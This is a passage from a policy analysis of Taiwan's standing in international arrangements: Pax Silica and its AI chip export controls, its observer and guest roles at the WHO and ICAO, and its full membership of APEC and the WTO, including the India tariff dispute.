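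Timing could also explain Taiwan's absence. Taipei and Washington were still negotiating a trade agreement in December 2025, and Helberg may have wanted to settle that first. The Stimson Center wrote in May 2026 that American officials had hinted at a later Taiwanese signature. The EU signed only after "months of internal deliberations", according to MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains*. Taipei does not appear to have hesitated in the same way, since it endorsed the principles within seven weeks of the first summit. The timing explanation becomes less convincing the longer Taiwan goes without signing.

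### What the bilateral statement does and does not replace

Taiwan probably gained more substance from the January statement than it would have from signing the declaration, which is much vaguer. According to BowerGroupAsia, the statement covers AI and semiconductor supply chains, certification of drone components, economic coercion, cooperation in third countries and tax barriers to investment. Taiwan's digital ministry said the January talks also produced an agreement to deepen cooperation on AI governance (Taiwan Today, *Taiwan, US reinforce digital cooperation*, 2026), although this may not include safety testing.

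However, the statement gives Taiwan no direct relationship with the other 23 signatories. It contains no promises between Taiwan and Japan or the Netherlands, for example. This matters little while the declaration is non-binding, but it would be a serious problem in a body with real duties, because a promise to Washington would not oblige Taiwan to admit a Japanese inspector or entitle it to an incident report from Germany. Taiwan's place in Pax Silica also depends on the goodwill of the US government, and a future administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could let the arrangement lapse.

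### Following control lists that others write

Taiwan has more experience of following export-control rules from outside the bodies that set them. Members of four multilateral regimes agree on which sensitive goods to license: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials. Taiwan belongs to none of them. It bases its own list of "strategic high-tech goods" on the European Union's dual-use list, which combines the four regimes' control lists. Taiwan's exporters therefore work to much the same technical definitions as exporters in member countries, but its officials have no vote when the members change them.

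Taiwan could follow the multilateral lists faithfully and still leave AI chips uncontrolled, because the American limits on these chips, which date from 2022, are national rules that the regimes have not adopted. To cover the chips, Taiwan has to follow the American rules directly.

It has done so selectively. The Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in June 2025, so Taiwanese firms now need government permission to deal with either. The United States had been warning Taiwan about Huawei for years. Gaps remained in August 2026, when a Taiwan-based researcher urged the government to review the companies that the United States had listed before 2022. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that the researcher opposed adopting every American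 designation automatically.

### AI chip exports to China were not a crime

A blacklist covers only the companies on it. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Taiwan did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime, although American rules required a license. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American law, but prosecutors had to charge them with some other Taiwanese offense. In May prosecutors had detained suspected chip smugglers for the first time, on charges of falsifying documents. The authorities suspected that the group had already sent at least one batch of servers through Japan to Hong Kong, according to the Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times carried as *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

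The gap came from how Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act treats destinations. China is on the list of restricted destinations, but only for twelve kinds of wafer-making equipment. The restriction does not cover finished chips or key wafer materials, as 王 and 許 explain in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026), a report for Taiwan's Public Television Service. Taiwan therefore restricted sales of some chipmaking machines to China but had no matching penalty for selling it chips.

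At the time of the Bloomberg report, officials were considering controls on sales to every customer in China, probably for chips above a certain processing power. Kung said on 17 June that the economics ministry had begun amending the laws but needed agreement from other parts of the government, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026). In October, Kung confirmed to Bloomberg that AI servers and advanced chips would go on the control list but gave no starting date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). Once the controls take effect, smugglers could face up to five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

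The legislature held a hearing on 2 November. 王 and 許 describe a proposed Article 13-2, which would add certain chips, wafer materials and components to the controls on China, raise the penalties and target shipments through third countries. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, thought the authorities could achieve the article's aims by expanding the published control list instead. The ministry also planned to align Taiwan's rules with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). That rule extends American licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

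None of this was in force by early December. Yam News' *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026) reported on 7 December that the ministry was still drafting the tighter controls, six months after they were first reported.

Without waiting for the new rules, prosecutors charged eight people over AI servers from the American company Super Micro that went illegally to China, 王 and 許 note. In October they indicted ten more for allegedly reselling American military-grade chips to Hong Kong for delivery to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026). These cases show that the authorities are willing to act, but they don't show how many chips still reach China illegally.

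Beijing objects to the whole policy. After the 2025 blacklisting, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that ingratiation with the United States would "only hurt and ruin Taiwan's interests". An analyst quoted in *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, warned that the planned controls would hollow out the island's technology industry. China can also retaliate. In April 2026 it brought in rules against foreign sanctions that apply outside its borders. According to Yam News, a researcher at a Taiwanese institute told a seminar that Taiwanese engineers living in Shanghai and elsewhere in China could face a greater risk of prosecution or exit bans.

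### Information, standards and compliance

The best evidence on information sharing is Helberg's account of the first summit, in which Taiwan joined the discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors. Helberg said Taiwan was in all the sessions where "one would expect" it to play an important role, so it may have missed others. Focus Taiwan reported that the two sides were also setting up working groups after the January statement. These could become a regular channel, but there is no public record of Taiwan receiving or supplying a document or warning through Pax Silica.

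Taiwan's influence on technical standards is equally hard to establish. It endorsed the declaration after others had signed it, and its part in the drafting, if any, is not public. PaxPass, a platform announced at the June summit, may be a better test. It will combine cargo verification, AI-based risk assessment and faster customs clearance. The State Department also planned to pilot a system in Panama that records the origin of chips and other AI goods, according to Taiwan Sun. If it works, the department would extend it to other "Pax Silica countries and economies", wording that could include Taiwan. The system's records would also be useful to a chip register, so it matters whether Taiwanese officials or companies help to design the system or only submit information to it.

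Pax Silica does not measure compliance by signatories or anyone else. Taiwan is tightening its export controls, but Kung attributed this to commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, under which the United States cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. The prospect of lower tariffs seems to have influenced Taipei more than its place at the summits did. American rules also apply to Taiwanese companies without any action by Taipei. Gigabyte, a server maker, has held back some orders for Southeast Asia while it waits for export licenses, Yam News reported, although Taiwan's own controls were still a draft.

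## Observer at the World Health Assembly, guest at the civil aviation assembly

Taiwan's participation in two UN agencies depended on Beijing, whereas its place in Pax Silica depends on Washington. Taiwan was an observer at the World Health Organization (WHO) from 2009 to 2016 and once attended the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for international flights, as a guest. These invitations came while relations with Beijing were warmer, before Tsai Ing-wen became president in May 2016, and neither agency has invited Taiwan since.

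The health case allows a better comparison than most because Taiwan had two separate links to the WHO: an observer seat and a contact point for disease alerts. The contact point opened a few months before Taiwan gained the seat and stayed open after Taiwan lost it. Anything that continued after 2016 probably did not depend on the seat.

### Who invited Taiwan to the health assembly

The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's 194 member states set its policies, gave China's seat to Beijing in 1972. From 1997, Taiwan's diplomatic allies asked the assembly to invite Taiwan as an observer. *The limits of global health diplomacy* (Herington and Lee, 2014) reports that they tried increasingly cautious names, including "Taiwan, health entity". All the requests failed, as did an application for full membership in 2007 under the name "Taiwan". The study draws on documents and nine interviews in Taiwan,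 but nobody from Beijing agreed to an interview.

Taiwan became an observer at the World Health Assembly after electing Ma Ying-jeou in 2008. Ma's party, the Kuomintang, accepts that there is one China but disagrees with Beijing about who rightfully governs it. On 28 April 2009 the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, faxed an invitation to "the Department of Health, Chinese Taipei". Taipei and Beijing had spent months negotiating the understanding behind it, according to Brookings' *Taiwan in the World Health Assembly*. Taiwan's delegates could join debates, attend side meetings and lobby members, but not vote. The Kuomintang said Taiwan was treated almost like a member state, while the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), then in opposition, said it was treated like an international charity.

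Taiwan's observer seat had a weak legal basis, because the WHO's constitution does not provide for observers. The Holy See attends as a non-member state, and Palestinian representatives attend under an assembly resolution. Taiwan, like the Red Cross federation, was in a group that the director-general invites one year at a time. It could therefore be admitted or dropped without an assembly vote. In 2010, after the second invitation, Yan already listed the yearly renewal among the unsettled questions.

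The decision formally belonged to the director-general, but Steven Solomon, the WHO's legal officer, described a narrower power in WHO's *COVID-19 Virtual Press conference* (2020). He said directors-general send invitations only when member states clearly support doing so, and that they sent them from 2009 to 2016 because "a diplomatically agreeable solution had been found". By 2020, he said, members had "divergent views", so the director-general had no mandate.

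Legal scholars disagree about whether the director-general needed Beijing's consent. Yu-Jie Chen (2020), in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, argued that the assembly's rules and the earlier invitations obviously gave the director-general discretion. Talmon (2020), in *Germany supports Taiwan's participation in the WHA as an observer*, argued that consent was required. The WHO's constitution lets the assembly invite national organizations only "with the consent of the Government concerned", and Talmon thought this must apply even more strongly to part of a state's territory. Talmon also noted that such exclusions are not new, since West Germany worked behind the scenes for more than 20 years to keep East Germany out of the WHO.

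Talmon's argument depends on Taiwan being part of China, which is the point in dispute, although Talmon is right that the WHO treats it that way. Chen explains better how the rules worked, since Margaret Chan sent eight invitations without an assembly vote. But the director-general's discretion has been of little use to Taiwan, because no director-general has ever invited it against Beijing's wishes.

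Chan's last letter, sent days before Tsai took office in 2016, cited the UN resolution on China's seat and the "One-China principle". Mentioning the principle was unprecedented, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Tsai's health minister attended anyway, but no letter came in 2017. In 2019, WHO spokesperson Christian Lindmeier said nobody should expect one without a "cross-strait understanding".

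Taiwan's allies still ask the World Health Assembly every year to invite Taiwan. The assembly hears two speakers for the proposal and two against, as Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA* explains, and then rejects it. In May 2026, the tenth year of Taiwan's exclusion, China and Pakistan spoke against the proposal. The Chinese delegate opposed Taiwan's participation "in any form", according to Reuters' *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly* (2026).

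### From SARS to a channel for alerts

Taiwan had no official relations with the WHO when SARS reached it in 2003. Its government tried to notify the WHO directly, but Herington and Lee found that official WHO notices to Taiwan came late and that politics blocked direct technical help. According to CIPS's *WHO*, a commentary from a Canadian policy center, Taiwanese doctors relied on the WHO's website and on other countries, especially the United States, for data. Taiwan's death toll was 81 according to Herington and Lee and 181 according to the commentary, and it is hard to say how many of those deaths faster information could have prevented. Herington and Lee's interviewees thought that Taiwan had coped relatively well and that the WHO's expertise was useful but not essential.

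In May 2005 China and the WHO's secretariat signed a confidential memorandum of understanding on contacts with Taiwan. According to Taiwan's Presidential Office, Taiwanese experts had to apply to the WHO five weeks before a technical meeting. The WHO then sent the application to China's health ministry for approval, and successful applicants attended as individuals. The memorandum also kept out senior officials. In remarks reprinted in UNPO's *Taiwan Membership Rejected by World Health Organisation*, China's health minister presented the arrangement as a concession that let the WHO invite Taiwanese experts. Both descriptions are accurate, but Taiwanese officials had attended some technical meetings as advisers before 2005 without any such procedure, so the memorandum mainly gave Beijing a say over each visit.

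The International Health Regulations provided the channel for alerts. Under these binding rules, countries report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO and receive warnings in return, and each country names an office as its contact point for these messages. In January 2009, three months before the first assembly invitation, Chan invited Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) to act as a contact point.

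Taiwan's contacts with the WHO through this channel also required Beijing's approval, even after 2008, when relations were warmest and Beijing was more willing to give it. In September 2010 senior WHO officials sent staff a confidential memo mentioning an arrangement, communicated by China's mission in Geneva, that "allows certain interactions and communications" between the secretariat and health authorities in Taipei. A Taiwanese legislator released the memo the next year, and the WHO confirmed it was authentic. The Taipei Times (2011) reported that staff were to list information about Taiwan under China, even though the WHO's letters used the name "Chinese Taipei". Ma's government protested but kept sending delegations.

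### Did the observer seat open technical meetings?

Much of the WHO's scientific exchange takes place in technical meetings rather than at the assembly, so attendance at those meetings is a better test of what Taiwan gained. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 187 applications to attend them from 2009 to 2019, of which 57 led to an invitation, and Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare also gives 57. Beijing counts people rather than meetings. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the number of Taiwanese experts approved over the past year at 18.

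| Years | Status at the assembly | Access to technical meetings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | None | Attended 21 of about 1,000 held | Herington and Lee, citing earlier work |
| 2011 | Observer | Applied for 21: 8 approved, 9 rejected, 4 unanswered | Herington and Lee, citing earlier work |
| 2009–2019 | Observer until 2016, then none | Applied for 187, invited to 57 | Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
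| Year to May 2026 | None | 18 experts approved, number of applications not given | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

These figures do not suggest that the seat made much difference. Taiwan attended about five meetings a year in 2005–2008, before it was an observer, and received about five invitations a year in 2009–2019, when it was an observer for most of the period. It did somewhat better in 2011, but only eight of its 21 applications that year were approved. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts meetings attended and the second counts invitations, and Taipei's 2009–2019 total does not separate the observer years from the three that followed.

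Taiwan's government saw larger benefits at the time. In 2010 Taiwan Today, a government publication, said observer status had let local experts join conferences, clinical studies and training on the H1N1 flu pandemic. Chen (2018), in *Universal Participation Without Taiwan*, also judged Taiwan's participation in the assembly and the alert network since 2009 a significant improvement. But Taiwan gained observer status and access to the alert network in the same year, during the same thaw, so observer status may not have caused these benefits.

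### The email of 31 December 2019

The alert channel's most important test came three years after Taiwan had lost its seat. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan CDC saw online reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan and emailed the WHO's contact office for the health regulations. DT Next's *Taiwan, WHO spar again over coronavirus information sharing* reported that Taiwan's health minister, Chen Shih-chung, read out the email the following April. Taiwan CDC had mentioned at least seven cases of "atypical pneumonia" and a statement by the Wuhan authorities that they did not believe it was SARS. It also wrote that "cases have been isolated for treatment" and asked the WHO for any relevant information, but did not use the phrase "human-to-human transmission".

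Taipei maintains that the email was nevertheless a warning. Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) explains that people in China commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS, which spreads between humans. A public health professional could have seen from this term and the mention of isolation that the disease might be contagious. Taiwan CDC felt unable to say so outright because it had no cases of its own to study.

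The WHO disputes this reading. Michael Ryan, its emergencies director, told reporters that the email contained nothing beyond what the news media had already reported, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that other countries had already asked for clarification and that the first report had come from Wuhan itself. Third World Network's fuller version of his remarks adds that Taiwan had asked "like any other entity who wanted clarification". CGTN's *Mainland* (2020) reported that Beijing made the same point about the wording and accused Taipei of exploiting the virus to promote independence.

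The WHO is right about the email's wording. Taipei's explanation of why it mentioned isolation is believable, but a specialist could have drawn the same conclusion from public sources. ProMED Mail, a disease outbreak alert service, carried reports of the Wuhan cluster at about the same time, according to CIDRAP's *WHO pushes back on accusations as COVID-19 remakes Ramadan*. The WHO probably learned little from the email that it could not already have known.

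The WHO's contact office replied to Taiwan with a short message saying it had forwarded the information to expert colleagues. China's disease control agency gave a fuller reply the same evening, sending Wuhan's public announcement of 27 cases, seven of them serious, in which the city reported no obvious spread between people, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019). Without waiting for confirmation, Taiwan began that day to screen passengers on flights from Wuhan before they left the plane. In mid-January it sent experts to the city, and then concluded that the disease could spread between humans.

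An observer seat probably wouldn't have changed any of this, since the assembly meets in May and the email went through a channel that was already open. Taiwan's status is a likely reason for the short reply if member states that wrote to the WHO in the same days received fuller answers. If they got the same brief acknowledgement, the problem was how little the WHO knew or was willing to tell anyone.

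### Beijing's case that existing channels suffice

China's foreign ministry argues that Taiwan does not need a seat at the assembly. It calls Taiwan's exchange of information with the WHO under the health regulations "unimpeded and full-fledged", and says the two sides of the Strait also share information on outbreaks directly. The ministry calls the claim that there is a gap in the world's defenses against disease "a politically-driven lie". When Taipei criticized the 2005 memorandum in 2020, a Chinese spokesperson said that joining technical activities was "a smooth process" for Taiwanese experts, China Daily reported.

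Some of the evidence supports Beijing's position. In May 2020, three years into the exclusion, Solomon listed contacts that Taiwan still had with the WHO. Taiwanese experts were contributing to three WHO networks on COVID-19, including one on vaccines, and two had attended the WHO's research forum. Taiwan also had access to the secure website where the WHO posts alerts for governments. Gian Luca Burci, a former chief lawyer of the WHO, called it "probably the only organization in the UN system that has contacts with Taiwan", according to Health Policy Watch's *Taiwan the contested bone of global health diplomacy amid pandemic mayhem*.

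But "unimpeded" is hard to defend. By Taipei's count, about 70% of its applications for technical meetings failed, and Beijing's figure of 18 approved experts is not enough to refute this without the number who applied. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in 2020 that the WHO mostly did not pass Taiwan's reports on to other countries, and that Taiwan could not join the network through which the WHO coordinates its response to outbreaks. The World Medical Association's *WMA Council Resolution on Observer Status for Taiwan* notes that Taiwan's contact details are missing from the WHO's online portal for the health regulations. A foreign official who wanted to warn Taiwan would have to find the right office by other means. These complaints come from Taipei and its supporters, but the approval procedure is itself an impediment, and China's ministry confirms that the procedure is still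 in use.

It is harder to show that the restrictions have damaged anyone's health since 2009. Taiwan's early response to COVID-19 was among the most successful in the world, and none of the examples Taipei gave in 2020 was a specific alert it had missed. This may be partly because Taiwan learned after SARS not to rely on the WHO. A poorer jurisdiction, or one without American help, would probably have suffered more from the same restrictions.

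Beijing also cites the many governments that wrote to the director-general in 2026 to oppose Taiwan's participation. *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」* (胡, 2026) reported that in September a Taiwanese magazine published what it presented as leaked Chinese diplomatic documents. According to the documents, which are unverified, Beijing prepared arguments for friendly governments weeks before the assembly opened. Even if they are genuine, they describe a common form of lobbying between governments, and Taiwan's allies also coordinate their proposals with Taipei.

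### One meeting as the Council president's guest

In aviation, Taiwan received much less. ICAO holds an assembly in Montreal every three years, and a smaller Council runs the organization in between. In 2013 the Council's president, Roberto Kobeh González, invited Jean Shen, the head of Taiwan's Civil Aeronautics Administration, to attend the assembly as a personal guest (Shan, 2013, *Taiwan invited to ICAO meet as guest*). The invitation used the name "Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2013, *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to Taiwan's presence at the 38th Session*). Shen took a delegation of nine, the first from Taiwan in 42 years, Taiwan Today reported.

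Kobeh told Taiwanese reporters that China had suggested the word "guest" after opposing an American proposal to make Taiwan an observer, the Taipei Times (2013) reported. ICAO's rules may explain why Beijing cared about the difference. Under Rule 5 of the assembly's procedure, observers represent "non-Contracting States and international organizations", according to *Taiwan's Meaningful Participation in the ICAO Assembly (Summary)*, a Taiwanese briefing published by SKNVibes (2016). Taiwan is not an international organization, so observer status would have implied that it was a state outside the convention. The rules had no category for a guest of the president, so inviting Taiwan as one avoided that implication but gave it no rule to rely on when seeking to attend the next assembly.

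ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its next assembly, in September 2016, four months after Tsai's inauguration. An ICAO spokesperson told Reuters that the agency follows the UN's "One China" policy and that China had asked for Taiwan to be invited in 2013 but had not done so this time, according to NDTV (2016). Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council had approached Beijing in August and been "flatly rejected". Taiwanese officials traveled to Montreal anyway to meet friendly governments outside the assembly.

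ICAO has held three more assemblies, in 2019, 2022 and 2025, without inviting Taiwan. Before the 2025 assembly, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) wrote to the ICAO Council's president that "established precedent" called for Taiwan's participation. But one invitation followed by repeated refusals is weak precedent, and ICAO had already explained in 2016 that it had invited Taiwan in 2013 at China's request.

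### Running a busy airspace from outside ICAO

Taiwan's day-to-day air traffic work does not depend on a seat at the International Civil Aviation Organization. Taiwan runs the Taipei flight information region, a block of airspace in which one authority guides aircraft and warns them of hazards. The region covers 180,000 square nautical miles and borders those run from Fukuoka, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Manila. More than 1.53 million flights used it in 2015, according to a letter to the editor in The Washington Times (2016). Taiwan's controllers hand aircraft over to neighboring regions every day and publish notices to pilots for their own. When China held live-fire drills around the island in August 2022, Taiwan turned to Japan and the Philippines to arrange alternative routes.

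Taiwan is left out of ICAO's rule-making. ICAO's standards are in the annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, and ICAO sends proposed changes to its member states, but not to Taiwan, for comment before the Council adopts them. Taiwan learns of changes from published documents, friendly aviation authorities and the industry, usually later than members do and after the chance to comment has passed. Its Civil Aviation Act then allows its authorities to adopt the convention's standards as domestic rules, much as Taiwan uses export-control lists that others write.

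*Taiwan's Meaningful Participation in the ICAO Assembly*, a paper by Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that Taiwan could contribute to these standards as well as follow them. Taiwan has relevant experience. It carried out lengthy reviews after plane crashes in 2014 and 2015, and its airports have had to become good at judging when to stop and restart flights around typhoons. Alan Romberg of the Stimson Center warned in 2016 that other countries would lose whatever Taiwan had learned. This seems too strong, since accident reports are public and airlines share lessons, but nobody from Taiwan can write those lessons directly into a draft standard.

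ICAO checks compliance by auditing how well governments license pilots, certify airlines and investigate accidents. The audits cover member states, so Taiwan has no ICAO score. However, the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards if their airlines fly to the United States, and Taiwan has passed. The airlines' trade association also audits individual carriers, including Taiwan's largest. These checks are good evidence that Taiwan's oversight is sound, but the American assessment is pass or fail and gives much less detail than an ICAO audit.

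### The M503 flight route

M503 is a north–south air route over the Taiwan Strait. It lies within the region controlled from Shanghai but comes within about four nautical miles of the median line, an unofficial boundary that aircraft from the two sides long avoided crossing. In January 2015 China announced it would open M503 and three connecting routes to cities on its coast. Taipei objected that the flights would pass too close to its own traffic and military training areas. After talks, China agreed to shift the flights six nautical miles west, allow only southbound traffic and leave the connecting routes closed for now. M503 opened that March.

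By January 2018 official dialogue had stopped. China then opened M503 to northbound flights and began using the connecting routes without Taipei's agreement. In protest, Taipei withheld approval for extra Lunar New Year flights that two Chinese airlines had planned, which mostly inconvenienced Taiwanese people trying to get home. In February 2024, weeks after Lai Ching-te won Taiwan's presidential election, China dropped the six-mile shift. It has since opened the connecting routes to eastbound traffic, toward Taiwan.

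Beijing says the routes lie in airspace it manages, relieve congestion and do not need Taipei's consent. Taipei cites ICAO guidance that authorities should coordinate route changes with the neighbors they affect. Both positions have some basis, since China does control that airspace, but a route so close to its edge also affects controllers on the other side. ICAO would be an obvious place to discuss this. A member state in Taiwan's position could take a formal complaint to the ICAO Council, but Taiwan, which is not a member, can only write letters.

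A seat at ICAO might not have solved the problem, however. ICAO rarely forces a large member to change a route, and the 2015 compromise came from talks between Taipei and Beijing, not from Taiwan's visit to Montreal two years earlier. Talks might have produced another compromise in 2018 if the two sides had still been holding them. The M503 dispute is therefore better evidence of the effect of ending those talks than of the value of a guest invitation. An inspecting body would face the same difficulty if safety depended on cooperation between Taipei and Beijing and it had no procedure for handling disputes between them.

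### Results on the three yardsticks, and what standing status would have changed

The health regulations channel was more useful to Taiwan for sharing information than the observer seat was. It carried messages in both directions, though the answers sometimes contained little detail, and it stayed open after the change of government. The ICAO visit lasted eleven days and created no continuing channel.

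Neither invitation gave Taiwan much influence on technical standards. Its clearest success at the WHO came in 2005, when it had no seat. Members revising the health regulations that year included a clause on "universal application" after lobbying by Taiwan and its allies, according to Herington and Lee. Taiwan later used the clause to argue for its contact point. At ICAO, being a guest at the assembly gave Taiwan no part in the comment and revision process that produces the standards.

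Neither invitation subjected Taiwan to compliance inspections. The health regulations rely mostly on countries' reports about themselves, and the Taiwanese aviation chief's attendance as a guest in Montreal did not lead ICAO to send auditors to Taipei.

Standing observer status would have mattered mainly because the assembly would have had to decide publicly to remove Taiwan. Without it, Beijing could end Taiwan's observer years by withholding consent. Taiwan might well have lost a vote on its removal, given how easily its allies' proposals fail. But some governments that were content to say nothing in 2017 would have had to defend an expulsion, and Taiwanese voters would not have gone to the polls in 2016 knowing that the seat depended on the result.

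It is unclear whether Taiwan could ever have obtained standing status. Beijing opposed observer status for years because it feared setting a precedent, and it probably accepted the yearly invitation letter in 2009 because it could stop the next one. Georgetown Law's *Taiwan and the World Health Organization* proposes amending the WHO's constitution so that non-state entities can take part without a vote. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members, so one is very unlikely while China objects. A new organization could include such a category from the start, when no existing member would have to give anything up.

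Even a permanent seat at the assembly would not have removed the approval procedure for technical meetings, which comes from the separate 2005 memorandum. Standing access to the expert networks and a listing in the alert portal would have helped Taiwan's doctors more. Taiwan did have one forum that required no invitation, APEC, where it and China are both members. Former Taiwanese officials told Herington and Lee that APEC's health task force was one of the main routes by which the two sides exchanged health information.

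## Economy and customs territory: APEC and the WTO

Taiwan and China are both full members of APEC and the WTO, so nobody has to renew Taiwan's place each year. APEC's members avoided the question of statehood with a 1991 political deal about names and attendance, while the WTO uses a legal category, the separate customs territory.

### Three economies admitted together

APEC began in 1989 with twelve members. *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (1991), a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file on Hong Kong's entry, records that ministers at the second ministerial meeting, in 1990, described APEC as a "non-formal forum" for representatives of "economies" and listed China, Taiwan and Hong Kong as economies important to the region. Governments that did not recognize Taiwan could therefore take part alongside it without implying anything about its status.

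According to a British background note, *Asia Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)*, Beijing first proposed membership for itself and observer status for Taiwan and Hong Kong. The existing members did not favor this and decided that all three should join at the same time. Because APEC works by consensus, simultaneous entry also meant that none of the three could join first and block the others.

South Korea, the next host, negotiated the details. Beijing and Taipei accepted a Korean compromise in August 1991, and in October each signed a memorandum with South Korea, the Taipei Times reported. Beijing therefore did not have to sign anything with Taipei. Taiwan agreed to use the name "Chinese Taipei" and to keep its foreign minister and vice foreign minister away from APEC meetings.

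Officials also worried about smaller matters of wording. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office file shows that an official working on Hong Kong's entry advised the Koreans to replace "full participants" with "members" in their press release, because China might object. The Koreans, who had apparently cleared the draft with the other delegations, were reluctant. The joint statement from the Seoul meeting that November, APEC (1991), lists Chinese Taipei under T, between Singapore and Thailand and well away from China.

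Beijing has long maintained that the memorandum distinguishes a sovereign state, China, from two regional economies, while Taipei regards itself as a full and equal member. The word "economy" allows for both views, which is probably why the arrangement has lasted.

The 1991 terms did not cover leaders' meetings, because APEC had none until the Seattle summit of 1993. Taiwan's president did not attend that summit, and every president since has sent an envoy instead. This practice, which 星島日報's *深圳APEC* (2026) calls the Seattle model, filled the gap in the terms to Taiwan's disadvantage.

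### The customs territory clause

Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement lets any "State or separate customs territory" join if it has "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations". A customs territory is a place that applies its own tariffs or trade rules to a substantial part of its trade. It has full autonomy if its government can set those rules, and change them to keep its commitments, without another government's permission. It must also have this autonomy over the other subjects of WTO agreements, such as services and intellectual property. A candidate must also agree terms with the existing members. They can formally approve its membership by a two-thirds majority, but in practice they seek consensus.

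Taiwan clearly meets the first two conditions, since its own government sets its tariffs. The clause concerns only a government's ability to carry out trade commitments, which is what the other members need to know about. A note to the agreement defines "country" to include customs territories, so they keep their full rights under provisions that use that word.

Hong Kong and Macau joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, through the sponsorship of Britain and Portugal, which then governed them. If Taiwan had sought sponsored entry, Beijing could have claimed to be its sponsor. Taiwan instead applied directly in January 1990 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a name that lists the islands it governs.

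Beijing can accept the category of customs territory because it does not contradict China's claim to Taiwan. Hong Kong and Macau are now Chinese territory and remain separate WTO members.

### Why China went first

China had been negotiating entry since 1986 and did not want Taiwan to join before it did. In September 1992 GATT's council opened talks with Taiwan on the understanding that it would decide on China's terms first. The council's chairman, citing UN General Assembly Resolution 2758, stated that members acknowledged the view that there is only one China. The chairman added that Taiwan would be represented along the same lines as Hong Kong and Macau, with no implication for sovereignty.

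Taiwan had largely settled its terms with other WTO members by the end of the 1990s, but the understanding that China would join first delayed Taiwan's accession by years. This order also carried a risk for Taiwan, because China, once a member, could have held up its application indefinitely.

WTO ministers meeting in Doha approved China's membership on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's on 11 November. China's membership took effect on 11 December and Taiwan's on 1 January 2002. The timing let China join first, as it had insisted, but gave it no say in Taiwan's approval because it was not yet a member. Neither government used a clause that would have let it refuse WTO obligations toward the other.

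### What each membership allows

| | APEC | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's designation | Chinese Taipei | Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu (Chinese Taipei) |
| Decisions | By consensus, not binding | By consensus, with voting in reserve; agreements are binding |
| Who represents Taiwan | No foreign minister or vice foreign minister; an envoy in place of the president | Taipei's choice of minister and ambassador |
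| Information | Voluntary exchange in working groups | Members must notify many kinds of trade rule |
| Complaints about another member | Discussion only | Questions in committee, then a legal case |

The WTO's notification rule probably matters more from day to day than its dispute cases. A government that plans a new technical regulation affecting trade must usually send the draft to the WTO and give other members time to comment, normally 60 days. Taiwan receives these drafts at the same time as other members and can object before they become law, a chance it does not get in aviation.

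### Suing India over phone tariffs

Taiwan's case against India is a good test of equal legal rights, because the European Union and Japan brought similar cases at about the same time. India had promised in the WTO to charge no duty on a range of technology products. From 2014 it introduced duties of up to 20% on mobile phones and other telecommunications equipment. The EU and Japan requested formal consultations in spring 2019, and Taiwan followed in September.

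India argued that its commitments covered only products in a 1996 agreement on information technology, and that an error had occurred when officials moved those commitments to newer product codes. The panel, a group of trade experts who act as judges, rejected these arguments. In April 2023 it found that India had broken its commitments and recommended that India bring its duties into line with them.

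Taiwan could not enforce the ruling. A panel report becomes binding once members adopt it, but the losing side can appeal first, and the WTO's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. India appealed the reports in the cases Japan and the EU had won, which left both without a remedy. Taiwan and India repeatedly asked members to postpone adopting the report in their case, at least through 2024. Taipei may have preferred to negotiate, since Taiwanese manufacturers were by then building phones in India.

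Taiwan's equal rights were effective in this dispute, since its case went about as far as those of two of the world's largest economies. A panel ruled in its favor without anyone having to settle its status. The WTO's enforcement failed for Taiwan, as it did for recognized states.

### Questioning China over fruit

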